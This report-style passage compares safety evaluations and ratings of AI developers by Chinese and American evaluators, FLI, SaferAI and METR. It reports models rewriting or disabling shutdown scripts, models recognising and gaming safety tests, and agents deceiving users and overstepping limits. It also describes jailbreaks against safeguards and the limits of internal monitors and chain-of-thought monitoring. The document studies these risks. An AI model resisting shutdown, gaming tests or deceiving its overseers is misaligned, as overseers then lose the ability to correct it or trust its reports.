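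The platform's first report, for the third quarter of 2025, was unfavorable to Chinese developers. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low Risk Indices in all four areas. Cyber, biological and chemical risk spiked early for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax, then declined. Biological risk rose steeply for Tencent's models. Models from xAI, an American company, had the sharpest rise in loss-of-control risk.

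The Claude and GPT families were also the only ones that always scored above 80 out of 100 on a test of 31 jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. On one set of harmful biology questions, 15% of all the models refused more than 80% of the time.

### Shanghai: the best attackers are American

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, sorts models into green, yellow and red risk zones. Its first assessment, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), placed no model in the red zone in any of seven risk areas. All were in the green zone for cyberattacks and for doing AI research without human control, but some reasoning models were in the yellow zone for deception or self-replication.

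Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, updated the assessment in February with 13 newer models, eight of them Chinese and five American. DeepSeek was not among them. Their cyberattack benchmark has 32 simulated environments in four groups: single vulnerable machines (A), networks that mix vulnerable and harmless machines (B), networks an attacker must cross step by step (C), and machines behind a firewall (D). A model gets five attempts at each task, and its total is

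$$0.2A + 0.3B + 0.3C + 0.2D$$

where each letter stands for the share of tasks solved in that group. The table gives the totals for the ten models tested, along with how often each model succeeded in manipulating the vote of another AI model. Higher numbers mean more dangerous abilities.

| Model | Developer | Cyberattack score | Votes manipulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 0.335 | 77.4% |
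| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 0.280 | 65.3% |
| Qwen3-max | Alibaba | 0.190 | 87.5% |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | ByteDance | 0.170 | 94.4% |
| GLM-4.7 | Z.ai | 0.166 | 83.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 0.161 | 92.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | MiniMax | 0.153 | 68.0% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | ByteDance | 0.075 | 91.7% |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | 0.063 | 71.4% |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 0.012 | 79.2% |

Liu and colleagues write that no model solved any of the three firewall tasks, but their table shows Claude, GPT-5.2 and MiniMax each solving one. If the text is right, those three models' totals drop by about 0.07, but the order of the ten models stays the same.

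The cyberattack score records only whether attacks succeed, so a model that refuses to attack gets the same score as one that does not know how. Using it as a safety ranking would put xAI first and Anthropic last, almost the reverse of the company rankings. A more capable model also gives its developer more to guard against, and the company rankings largely measure how well the developer does so.

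Neither country's models are clearly worse on persuasion. The Chinese models manipulated 83% of votes on average and the American ones 79%. In a second experiment, the American models were slightly better at reversing another model's opinion.

### Beijing: Claude first, DeepSeek close to GPT

The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance tests mostly for unsafe behaviour. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 22 models on 94 kinds of risk, from privacy violations to loss of control, and combined the results for 18 into one ranking. Claude models ranked safest, with DeepSeek and GPT models alongside them or close behind. Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama were less consistent under attack.

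The researchers also tried five jailbreak methods. Llama models had seemed robust to direct requests for harmful content, but the attacks raised their failure rate several-fold, and in some cases by orders of magnitude, while Claude's failure rate sometimes fell.

They also found that DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a version tuned for long chains of reasoning, was less safe than the ordinary DeepSeek-V3.2 on several measures. A company grade cannot easily reflect this difference, because a developer gets one grade however many models it releases.

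Yi Zeng, a co-author of the paper, was also on the FLI panel that gave DeepSeek mostly F grades in July. Most of FLI's domains concern what a company does and publishes, so Zeng did not necessarily apply two standards.

### A paid test and an unpaid test of DeepSeek

*DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), by the consultancy Concordia AI, tested the August version of V4 Pro and compared it with the April version, Z.ai's GLM 5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. In all five risk areas, V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities were below those of both the best closed model and the best open-weight model. It could help a user find and exploit software vulnerabilities, but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself.

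Its safeguards were much better than in April, though still weak against a determined attacker. When Concordia adapted its jailbreaks to the model, safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Extra guardrails around the model restored 18 to 47 points. In tests of whether the model would accept being shut down, it rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of relevant cases without the guardrails and in 12% with them.

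That last result is in some tension with the framework Concordia wrote with Z.ai. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control off their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that releasing weights makes it worse. But anyone who downloads V4 Pro can run it without guardrails, and Concordia found that the model resisted shutdown more than three times as often without them.

DeepSeek paid Concordia, which is an obvious reason to doubt the findings. Concordia says the two agreed in advance on a fee that didn't depend on the outcome, and that DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings. Those are good terms, but a consultancy that hopes for more commissions still has some reason to be lenient.

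An unpaid test gives a rough check on the paid evaluator's result. In October, Fangcun AI, whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations of a different DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash, without taking money, computing power or special access from the company, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). After a warning that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests, but in only 2% when Fangcun explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. The paid evaluator's figure was no lower, at 40%, though the models and scenarios differ, so the closeness of the two figures may be a coincidence.

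Both groups warn that the models often seemed to realise they were in a test. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models' awareness of being tested rose from near zero to close to American levels within a few months. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the finding to Neo Research and names V4 Pro as one of the models. A model would look safer than it is if it behaved well only under observation. It might also look more dangerous than it is, because it may resist a shutdown that it does not believe is real.

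### The American government's tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the US Commerce Department. Its most detailed recent test of a Chinese model is the *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026). The table gives some of the scores, as percentages.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building attacks on a browser component) | 21.4 | – | 38.1 | 40.7 |
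| CTF-Archive (hacking challenges) | 39.3 | 32 (estimated) | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| PortBench (rewriting software, private test) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| SMT 2025 (school mathematics) | 97.8 | 95.7 | 95.7 | 98.7 |

CAISI combines such results into one estimate of ability. It assumes that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

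$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \delta)}}$$

and finds the values that best fit the results of 35 models on 15 benchmarks. On the scale of CAISI's charts, a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model solves half the tasks of a certain difficulty, a model 400 points ahead should solve about 91% of them.

By this method, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, so it was about six months behind. CAISI had earlier put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

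A single figure for ability does not show how uneven the gap is. GLM-5.2 matches Opus 4.8 in science and mathematics, where every model scores near the maximum, but is far behind on PortBench. CAISI keeps PortBench private so that developers cannot train on the questions, but this also prevents Z.ai and everyone else from checking the result.

CAISI and UK AISI then tested Kimi K3, made by the Beijing company Moonshot. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. GLM-5.2 had scored 21.4% on the same benchmark in CAISI's own report, so gaps of two or three points mean little. Kimi K3 did not gain full control of a target in any of 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so in about 20. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with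 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models.

Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while two closed models had completed it six and seven times. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result applies mainly to small, poorly protected organisations. The institutes' estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability is less certain than the others because it relies on ExploitBench alone.

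### Comparing safeguards fairly

CAISI found GLM-5.2's safeguards mixed. The model refused most openly malicious hacking requests but never refused in ten tasks that involved building an attack. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

CAISI tested the American models with all their developers' filters in place, but tested GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights with nothing added. It acknowledges that Z.ai's own service might give different results. In Concordia's test, guardrails cut V4 Pro's shutdown resistance by more than two thirds, which suggests that such safeguards can matter a great deal.

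CAISI's choice is reasonable for assessing the risk from attackers, who can download the weights and bypass Z.ai's service. It is less fair to Z.ai as a judgment of what the company provides to its customers. The disagreement is about criteria, and Concordia handled it better by publishing results for both set-ups.

### Whether the two countries' evaluators disagree

Chinese and American evaluators largely agree on how far Chinese models trail American ones in hacking ability. In a Shanghai evaluation, GLM-4.7 scored about half as high as Claude and 59% as high as GPT. On CAISI's version of ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 56% as high as Claude and 53% as high as GPT. The models and tests were different, so the match is partly luck, but Chinese evaluators show no sign of hiding or exaggerating the American lead.

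The testers also mostly agree about safeguards. On Concordia's platform, Claude and GPT were the most resistant to jailbreaks, and CAISI also found American models stricter on biology. Stan reports that the American research group FAR.AI called V4 Pro's safeguards brittle in high-risk areas. Concordia reached much the same conclusion months later.

The clearest exception is the Beijing institute's ranking, which puts DeepSeek close to GPT. Concordia's platform rated GPT higher, so Chinese evaluators disagree on this comparison. One likely reason is that the Beijing ranking covers many everyday harms, on which nearly all the models did well, whereas Concordia's covers only severe risks.

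### National interests

The evaluators draw different lessons from similar findings. In 2025, when CAISI found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced through NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". In 2026, Concordia found that V4 Pro lagged in dangerous capabilities and treated this as mildly reassuring. Being worse at hacking makes a model less useful to some customers, but it also reduces the threat to everyone else.

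American companies have money at stake as well. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios that the heads of American AI companies would have little reason to lobby against open-weight models unless they saw them as serious competition (*China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results*, 2026). Maxwell (2026) reports in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* that by November the Trump administration was considering disclosure rules for American companies that use Chinese models. An unfavourable CAISI report could help justify such rules.

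CAISI's political position has also drawn criticism in the United States. In a letter to Lutnick, Khanna (2026), a Democratic member of Congress, complained that CAISI had no permanent leader, that one leader had lasted only four days, and that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. CAISI had counted censorship among DeepSeek's shortcomings in 2025, but none of the five areas in Concordia's DeepSeek test covers it. Whether a model that repeats its government's views is unsafe depends on values, so more testing would not resolve the disagreement.

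Chinese evaluators also have ties to developers. Concordia has written frameworks with both Z.ai and Shanghai AI Laboratory, so its work is not fully independent of theirs. Alibaba, Tencent, MiniMax and several state bodies contributed to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written mainly by Zeng's team in Beijing. It scores how prepared 24 countries are for AI risks but does not grade companies or cover military uses. FLI does discuss military uses, and notes American allegations of military ties that Alibaba and Z.ai deny.

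Findings that go against an evaluator's interests deserve the most trust, and both countries have produced some. Two Chinese institutes put Claude at or near the top for safety. CAISI called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and reported that no publicly known attack had hijacked it. CAISI also found DeepSeek V4 cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. Results that suit the evaluator, such as CAISI's safeguard comparison and the Beijing institute's high ranking of DeepSeek, need more checking.

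The World Internet Conference report calls for countries to coordinate their safety evaluations so that the results are comparable. Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led the report, and two SaferAI staff contributed. Ó hÉigeartaigh also led the 2023 review of company policies. CAISI and Concordia could start by testing the same version of one Chinese and one American model, with and without guardrails, on questions that neither developer has seen.

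## Existential safety: low grades for every developer

Raters disagree about Meta and DeepSeek, but they agree that no developer has shown how it would keep control of AI systems much more capable than people. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) gave Anthropic and OpenAI a D+ for existential safety, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six companies an F. No company got above a D in either of the two previous editions. In July 2025 FLI found a "striking lack of commitment" on safety, above all on the risk of losing control.

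In AI Lab Watch's July 2025 scores for narrower parts of existential safety, Google DeepMind had the highest scores for preventing scheming (8%) and for security against the most capable hackers (5%). Stelling and colleagues, who assess only written frameworks, call measures against loss of control "vastly underdeveloped" and find that companies typically describe open research directions instead.

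Low grades for every developer could mean that no company has an adequate plan, that the raters expect more than any company can yet deliver, or that the raters were already pessimistic.

### What FLI grades

The domain has four indicators.

| Indicator | What FLI looks for | What its staff found by June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | A detailed public plan for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities | No company explains how it would ensure control |
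| Internal monitoring and control | Ways to detect and stop misbehaving models inside the company | A working monitor at OpenAI, and commitments at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta |
| Technical safety research | Publications since 2023 on extreme risks | Anthropic 46, Google DeepMind 40, OpenAI 28, Meta 9, Alibaba 4, the rest 0 |
| Support for outside research | Mentoring, funding and deep access to models | Mentoring and funding only at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind |

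The strategy indicator is the most demanding. FLI wants research agendas that are "highly likely to solve the core alignment and control problems" very soon. Alignment means getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend. FLI also wants companies to state what would make them halt development, how they would stop insiders from using a superintelligent system to seize political power, and how people would share the benefits if AI caused mass unemployment.

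FLI also gives its reviewers a grading scale. An A requires a comprehensive strategy with quantitative safeguards, and a B requires a strategy likely to prevent catastrophe. A C is for a basic strategy with general preparedness and limited measurable safeguards, and a D is for vague or incomplete plans. An F means that a company has no credible strategy, lacks safeguards or "increases catastrophic-risk exposure".

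FLI counts only an F as a failing grade, so a company can pass with a vague plan. The reviewers thought six of the nine companies didn't have even a vague plan.

The scale gives reviewers a lot of discretion. The description of a C fits the three leading companies fairly well, but none of them got a C. A reviewer who thinks that racing to build superintelligence increases the risk of catastrophe could give an F even to a company with a careful plan. Google DeepMind has published 12 more papers than OpenAI but has the lower grade, so the number of papers evidently did not decide the grades.

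### The reviewers' reasons

The reviewers found "no explicit safety strategy" at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. These companies scored above the rest only because of their research and their support for outsiders. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan for reducing the risks "sensible but entirely inadequate". In December, FLI's reviewers had complained of a "foundational hypocrisy" because companies were racing to build artificial general intelligence without credible plans for preventing catastrophic misuse or loss of control.

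One reviewer argued at length against relying on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. The main objection was that "detection is not prevention", since a tool that reveals a model's hidden aim does not remove the aim or stop the model from acting on it. The reviewer also said that interpretability addresses most problems but not all, and that it leaves out the setting in which a model operates.

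A warning can prevent harm if someone acts on it in time, so the objection is only partly right. Zach Stein-Perlman allows for this in his criteria for AI Lab Watch, where he asks companies to prepare to catch some scheming models if they cannot reliably prevent scheming. Detection is less useful when a company has no firm rule about what to do next, and the four leading American developers have weakened their pledges to pause.

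The panel was also sceptical of chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a person or another model reads the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. A reviewer objected that companies present this text as the model's genuine reasoning when it may not be. OpenAI is cautious about training models against undesirable thoughts, because this could teach them to hide those thoughts. The company told FLI that some released models had accidentally received a limited amount of such training, but that it had fixed the cause and found no clear evidence that monitoring had become less reliable. Avoiding such training is sensible, but it cannot show that a model writes down everything that matters.

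One reviewer also thought alignment was inadequate as a main strategy because the largest harms so far, including psychosis, suicide and cyberattacks, arguably came from models that complied too well, by flattering vulnerable users or obeying malicious ones.

### What the companies say they will do

The three leaders have plans of a sort, which FLI's staff summarised for the reviewers. Anthropic's plan starts from uncertainty about how hard alignment will be. In 2023 the company described optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic futures and listed six long-term lines of research. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants interpretability tools that can "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

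Anthropic also promises to log all critical internal AI development once models can automate research in key domains. AI would then search the logs for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. The company admits that this plan has a weakness, because AI systems that may be very good at deception will do much of the research and analysis behind its risk assessments.

OpenAI expects AGI to arrive through continuous progress rather than in a single leap. It plans to learn as it goes, with several layers of safeguards and with humans in control. It already runs an internal monitor, a reasoning model that reads the full conversations of the company's coding agents, including their reasoning and tool use, and alerts the company to actions that may breach its rules or the user's intent.

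OpenAI's plans for governing superintelligence are less developed. In 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "we probably need superintelligence to figure out new governance mechanisms". FLI objects that this leaves the solution to the systems that need governing.

Google DeepMind's safety team proposes two defences against misaligned models, one in the model and one in the security of the surrounding system. Before deployment, developers would have to make a structured argument that the model lacks a dangerous ability or that they would catch it misbehaving.

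Z.ai told FLI that it has an internal strategy but has not published one, and that "there are still many uncertainties surrounding the relevant solutions". It also reported keeping logs of internal use for at least 30 days and monitoring suspicious outputs in real time. FLI found no strategy from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral.

The leading companies' plans are serious research programmes, but none of the nine companies has published an estimate of how likely its safeguards are to fail. A research programme can be well designed without anyone knowing whether it will succeed in time. The companies' admissions of uncertainty are good evidence that nobody has an adequate plan yet, because a company gains little by exaggerating its uncertainty.

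### OpenAI level with Anthropic, or with DeepSeek

Despite the low marks, FLI and AI Lab Watch disagree widely about OpenAI. FLI gives it the same grade as Anthropic, while AI Lab Watch gave it 0% for planning, the same as DeepSeek. The table shows AI Lab Watch's scores in safety research and in the three categories most relevant to preparing for future systems.

| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | DeepSeek |
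|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing scheming | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% | 2% |
| Extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% | 0% |
| *Weighted average of these three* | | 4.7% | 9.8% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% | 8% |

On preparation alone, OpenAI is level with DeepSeek, Meta and xAI. Its much higher overall score in AI Lab Watch came from testing its models, publishing research and sharing information about risks.

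FLI's existential safety domain mixes preparation with research, which helps OpenAI. AI Lab Watch's scores can roughly imitate the domain if planning stands in for strategy, scheming prevention for monitoring, and safety research for the other two indicators. With the four indicators weighted equally, Anthropic would get 38%, Google DeepMind 37%, OpenAI 19% and DeepSeek 5%.

Newer evidence may explain part of the remaining gap. In December 2025, FLI's reviewers still ranked the companies in the same order as this imitation, with Anthropic at 1.22, Google DeepMind at 1.15 and OpenAI at 1.00. By July 2026, OpenAI had published an account of its internal monitor, called for global governance institutions and committed $7.5 million to independent alignment research. Rounding may also partly explain the tie, because a D+ covers scores from 1.3 to just under 1.7.

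Neither rater found an explicit strategy at OpenAI. They disagree mainly about how much its other work makes up for that, which is a disagreement about criteria. They differ more over Google DeepMind's plan. AI Lab Watch gave it its highest planning score, but FLI did not count it as an explicit strategy.

### How far the standard is out of reach

FLI and SaferAI grade companies against fixed standards, not against each other, so every company can do badly at once. On a relative scale, the best company would get an A however poor its plan was.

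SaferAI's peer ceiling, the score a hypothetical company would get by copying its rivals' best provisions, helps explain why scores are low. Stelling and colleagues also calculate this ceiling for each category.

| Category | Peer ceiling | Median company |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 75% | 20% |
| Risk treatment | 54% | 21% |
| Risk identification | 47% | 16% |
| Risk analysis | 28% | 17% |
| Overall | 51% | 18% |

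The median company falls 82 points short of full marks. It could gain 33 of those points by copying commitments other companies have already made. No company has yet written a commitment that would earn the other 49. In risk analysis, copying would add only 11 points, because even the best existing work meets little of the standard.

A rough version of the same calculation for AI Lab Watch, combining the best score in each of its seven categories, gives the imaginary company 29%, only two points more than Anthropic. The result would be somewhat higher if it combined the best scores on individual criteria, as the SaferAI calculation does. The best scores for preparing for scheming and for extreme security were 8% and 5%, so a company could learn very little from its rivals about either.

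Stuart Russell, who sits on FLI's panel, has proposed a much stricter standard. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) quotes him as wanting proof that companies can reduce the yearly risk of losing control to one in a hundred million, in line with requirements for nuclear reactors. He adds that the companies admit the risk could be one in ten or higher. Even if spread evenly over a century, a one-in-ten risk would be about one in a thousand per year, or 100,000 times Russell's limit.

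No company could prove from experience alone that its risk is so small. It would need to understand in detail how failures happen, which researchers are still working out. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores "may be natural" in such a young field. A company can therefore fail Russell's test without having been careless.

Whether the standard is fair depends on how much developers can learn from mistakes. Older industries improved their safety gradually by studying accidents. Stelling and colleagues point out that some harms from AI could be irreversible or global, which would leave no chance to learn from them. If so, the field's youth explains the low scores but does not make the risk acceptable. But if OpenAI is right that progress will be continuous, developers may be able to find and correct failures while they are still small, and could meet the standards of a mature industry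 later.

A severe standard also makes companies harder to tell apart. In December, the highest and lowest existential safety scores were 1.22 points apart, the narrowest range of FLI's six domains. The range for information sharing was 2.89. Existential safety therefore lowers every company's total but affects their ranking less than the other domains do.

### Whether the panel's views set the level

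FLI has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and Axios notes that several of its reviewers share significant concerns about advanced AI. Russell joined in the warnings at a United Nations conference the same week the July 2026 index came out. David Krueger initiated the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, whose signatories want the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Another reviewer, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation.

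These positions separate the reviewers from the companies less than one might expect. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) reports that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI also signed Krueger's statement. Amodei puts the chance of a catastrophic outcome at roughly 25%. A developer whose chief executive says this can hardly object to a panel taking the danger seriously, though it can dispute the panel's view of what would be enough to address it.

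The reviewers' public concerns also vary. Tegan Maharaj's statement for the December edition was about surveillance, psychosis and chatbots that encourage children to kill themselves. The panel also complained that alignment was working too well, which reviewers chosen only for their fear of extinction would probably not have done.

FLI's staff may influence the grades through the evidence they prepare. Sabina Nong, who led the collection of evidence, told Krishan that no company has "any concrete idea" how to keep its models under human control. The staff's July 2026 summary for reviewers describes Anthropic as "arguably" the leading driver of the race to superintelligence, which is an opinion about the company's effect on the world in a sheet that is supposed to report its strategy. Anthropic still tied for the highest grade.

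FLI's own values show most clearly in its indicator on the October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reported that FLI recruited public figures including Prince Harry and Steve Bannon to sign the statement. FLI is therefore grading companies partly on whether they support its own campaign.

However, that indicator belongs to information sharing, so it has no direct effect on the existential safety grades. Z.ai's chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed the statement, but the company still got an F for existential safety. If the ten information-sharing indicators had equal weight, going from the lowest to the highest possible mark on this one would add 0.07 points to the overall score. That is small, but Z.ai finished only 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba, whose leaders did not sign.

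A direct test would compare the grades given by the reviewers most worried about extinction with the grades given by the others. Outsiders cannot do this because FLI keeps individual grades confidential and does not say who graded which domain. FLI acknowledges that panelists' backgrounds "inevitably shape their judgments".

If every reviewer who graded existential safety graded all eight companies, the December averages are possible only if six of the panel's eight members graded it. If two of those six gave Anthropic an F because they object to building superintelligence at all, the other four would have averaged about 1.8, which is a C-. Two very strict reviewers could therefore have lowered Anthropic's grade from a C- to a D, but the grade would have been low even without them.

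DeepSeek and Alibaba came last in December with averages of 0.00, which is possible only if every reviewer gave them both an F.

The panel's views may therefore explain why the leading developers got a D or D+ instead of something closer to a C. They are a poor explanation for why no developer got a high grade, especially since SaferAI, using criteria drawn from other industries, found measures against loss of control underdeveloped. But SaferAI and AI Lab Watch also focus on catastrophic risks, so no rater indifferent to those risks has checked the result.

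### Whether to grade it at all

Mistral comes closest to rejecting the existential safety domain. FLI's strategy indicator assumes that the companies are trying to build AGI, and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has said he does not believe in AGI. A rater could also object that nobody can check these grades against results, because the systems they concern do not exist yet.

Mistral pointed to a different danger, telling Axios that a handful of companies deciding behind closed doors what is safe for everyone else "is a risk that we would also highlight", and that open models are the check on that power. FLI's strategy indicator covers how a company would prevent extreme concentration of power, so Mistral could have earned some credit by developing this argument into a detailed plan.

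FLI treats open weights as support for outside researchers, who can study such models without asking permission. In December, two of its reviewers questioned this because releasing the weights of frontier models might do more harm than good. Releasing weights can therefore count for or against a company within the same domain, depending on which risk a reviewer considers greater.

Governments have already accepted part of FLI's premise. California requires developers to report a loss of control that causes death or injury. They must also report a model that deceives them to escape their controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. China's nonbinding *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* calls for strictly preventing a loss of control that could threaten humanity's survival. A rater who ignored loss of control would therefore omit a risk that both governments expect companies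 to manage.

Removing the existential safety domain would change FLI's grades more than its ranking. In July 2026, Anthropic would have risen from a C+ to a B- and OpenAI from a C to a C+, but only Z.ai and Alibaba could have changed places. Critics who think the domain is too speculative would see higher grades overall without it, but Anthropic would still be first and Mistral last.

In December, FLI asked companies either to present a credible plan for controlling AGI and superintelligence or to make clear that they do not intend to build such systems. Mistral could declare that it does not intend to build them, but FLI's grading scale does not specify what grade a company would get for doing so. The declaration would also be hard to reconcile with Mensch's promise to close much of the gap with the leading American companies, which are trying to build those systems.

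## What assessors with inside access found

The rankings rely almost entirely on what companies choose to publish. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has had access to unpublished models, data or staff at several of the ranked companies. Its findings give reasons to lower some grades but very little basis for changing the order of the companies.

### Four companies, one conclusion

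In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning that the models write out as they work. The companies also shared unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast it was improving. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) uses this evidence, along with METR's own tests and public sources, to assess whether AI agents inside the companies could have started a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

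METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises evidence that METR sorted into means, motive and opportunity. Agents could finish software projects that take human experts days or weeks if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgment and stealth. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived users or overstepped their limits to finish or appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, however, METR knew of no agent taking egregious action to gain long-term power. The companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour but was "of variable quality".

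METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

That conclusion covers all four companies together. METR doesn't name the companies with better or worse monitoring, and says it "made efforts not to invite salient comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety". It reports few findings for each company separately. One is that the best models at all four companies could not carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them out.

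The report therefore doesn't establish whether Google DeepMind belongs ahead of Meta, as the Future of Life Institute (FLI) thinks, or just behind it, as SaferAI does. METR probably knows a lot that would help answer this, because it wrote a private report for each company.

### Reading the list of participants

The four participants are also the top four in FLI's July 2026 index, though taking part is not necessarily a sign of a safer company. It does deserve some credit, since the companies had no right to approve the final report. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor edits in response.

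But METR let any company leave silently at any point before the company approved the use of its unpublished information, so outsiders can't tell whether xAI or Mistral declined, withdrew or was never invited. METR's website lists Amazon among the companies it has worked with to pilot risk assessments, yet Amazon is not one of the four in this report. It may simply have joined a different pilot.

### Low risk, for a reason that may not last

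METR has examined Anthropic in much more detail. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that misalignment in the company's models poses a low risk of catastrophe. It claims that these models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe misalignment is unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit much of the remaining harm.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They found the safeguards and alignment training much less persuasive. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

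The low-risk verdict is weak support for Anthropic's first place in the rankings, because a developer with careless staff and a weak model could get the same verdict for much the same reason. The verdict may also no longer hold as the models improve. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

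Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the wider access METR later received. Even so, examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made its monitoring look weaker to them than the public evidence did. FLI's reviewers would have read only the public version, so they could not have learned this.

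METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic's risk documents were mixed. In March, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence generally clear, though some parts could use more analysis. Two months later, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk from models automating research was very low, but found the evidence for this in Anthropic's report inadequate. The reviews covered different documents and risks, so they don't show that Anthropic's reporting got worse.

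### Where the public record misleads

FLI cannot verify companies' official statements, so a company could deceive it by lying. A company can also mislead raters by sounding more confident in public than it is in private.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report on how much AI was speeding up its research. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

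The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate but left out most of the uncertainty, which was important. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Public documents can also make a company look worse than it is. On internal monitoring, FLI's staff credited Anthropic only with commitments, but METR refers to software that Anthropic was already using to monitor its agents. FLI may therefore have given Anthropic too little credit for having a monitor. However, the material withheld in August suggests that readers of the public report would have overestimated how well Anthropic's monitoring worked.

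SaferAI has warned of both errors in its own method, and METR's work suggests that they also affect raters who read more widely. Anthropic is not the only company whose own account leaves things out. Mowshowitz found an outside account of an OpenAI incident far more revealing than the company's (*METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026).

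### Trusting the assessor instead

When assessors have inside access, readers rely somewhat less on the company's word and more on the assessor's. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the October review, though it removed nothing. It then loosened its terms. Akinai (2026) reports in a Japanese news article, *Anthropic gives six METR staff employee-level access*, that from mid-October six METR staff could use nearly the same tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic also gave up any veto over publication of METR's risk analysis.

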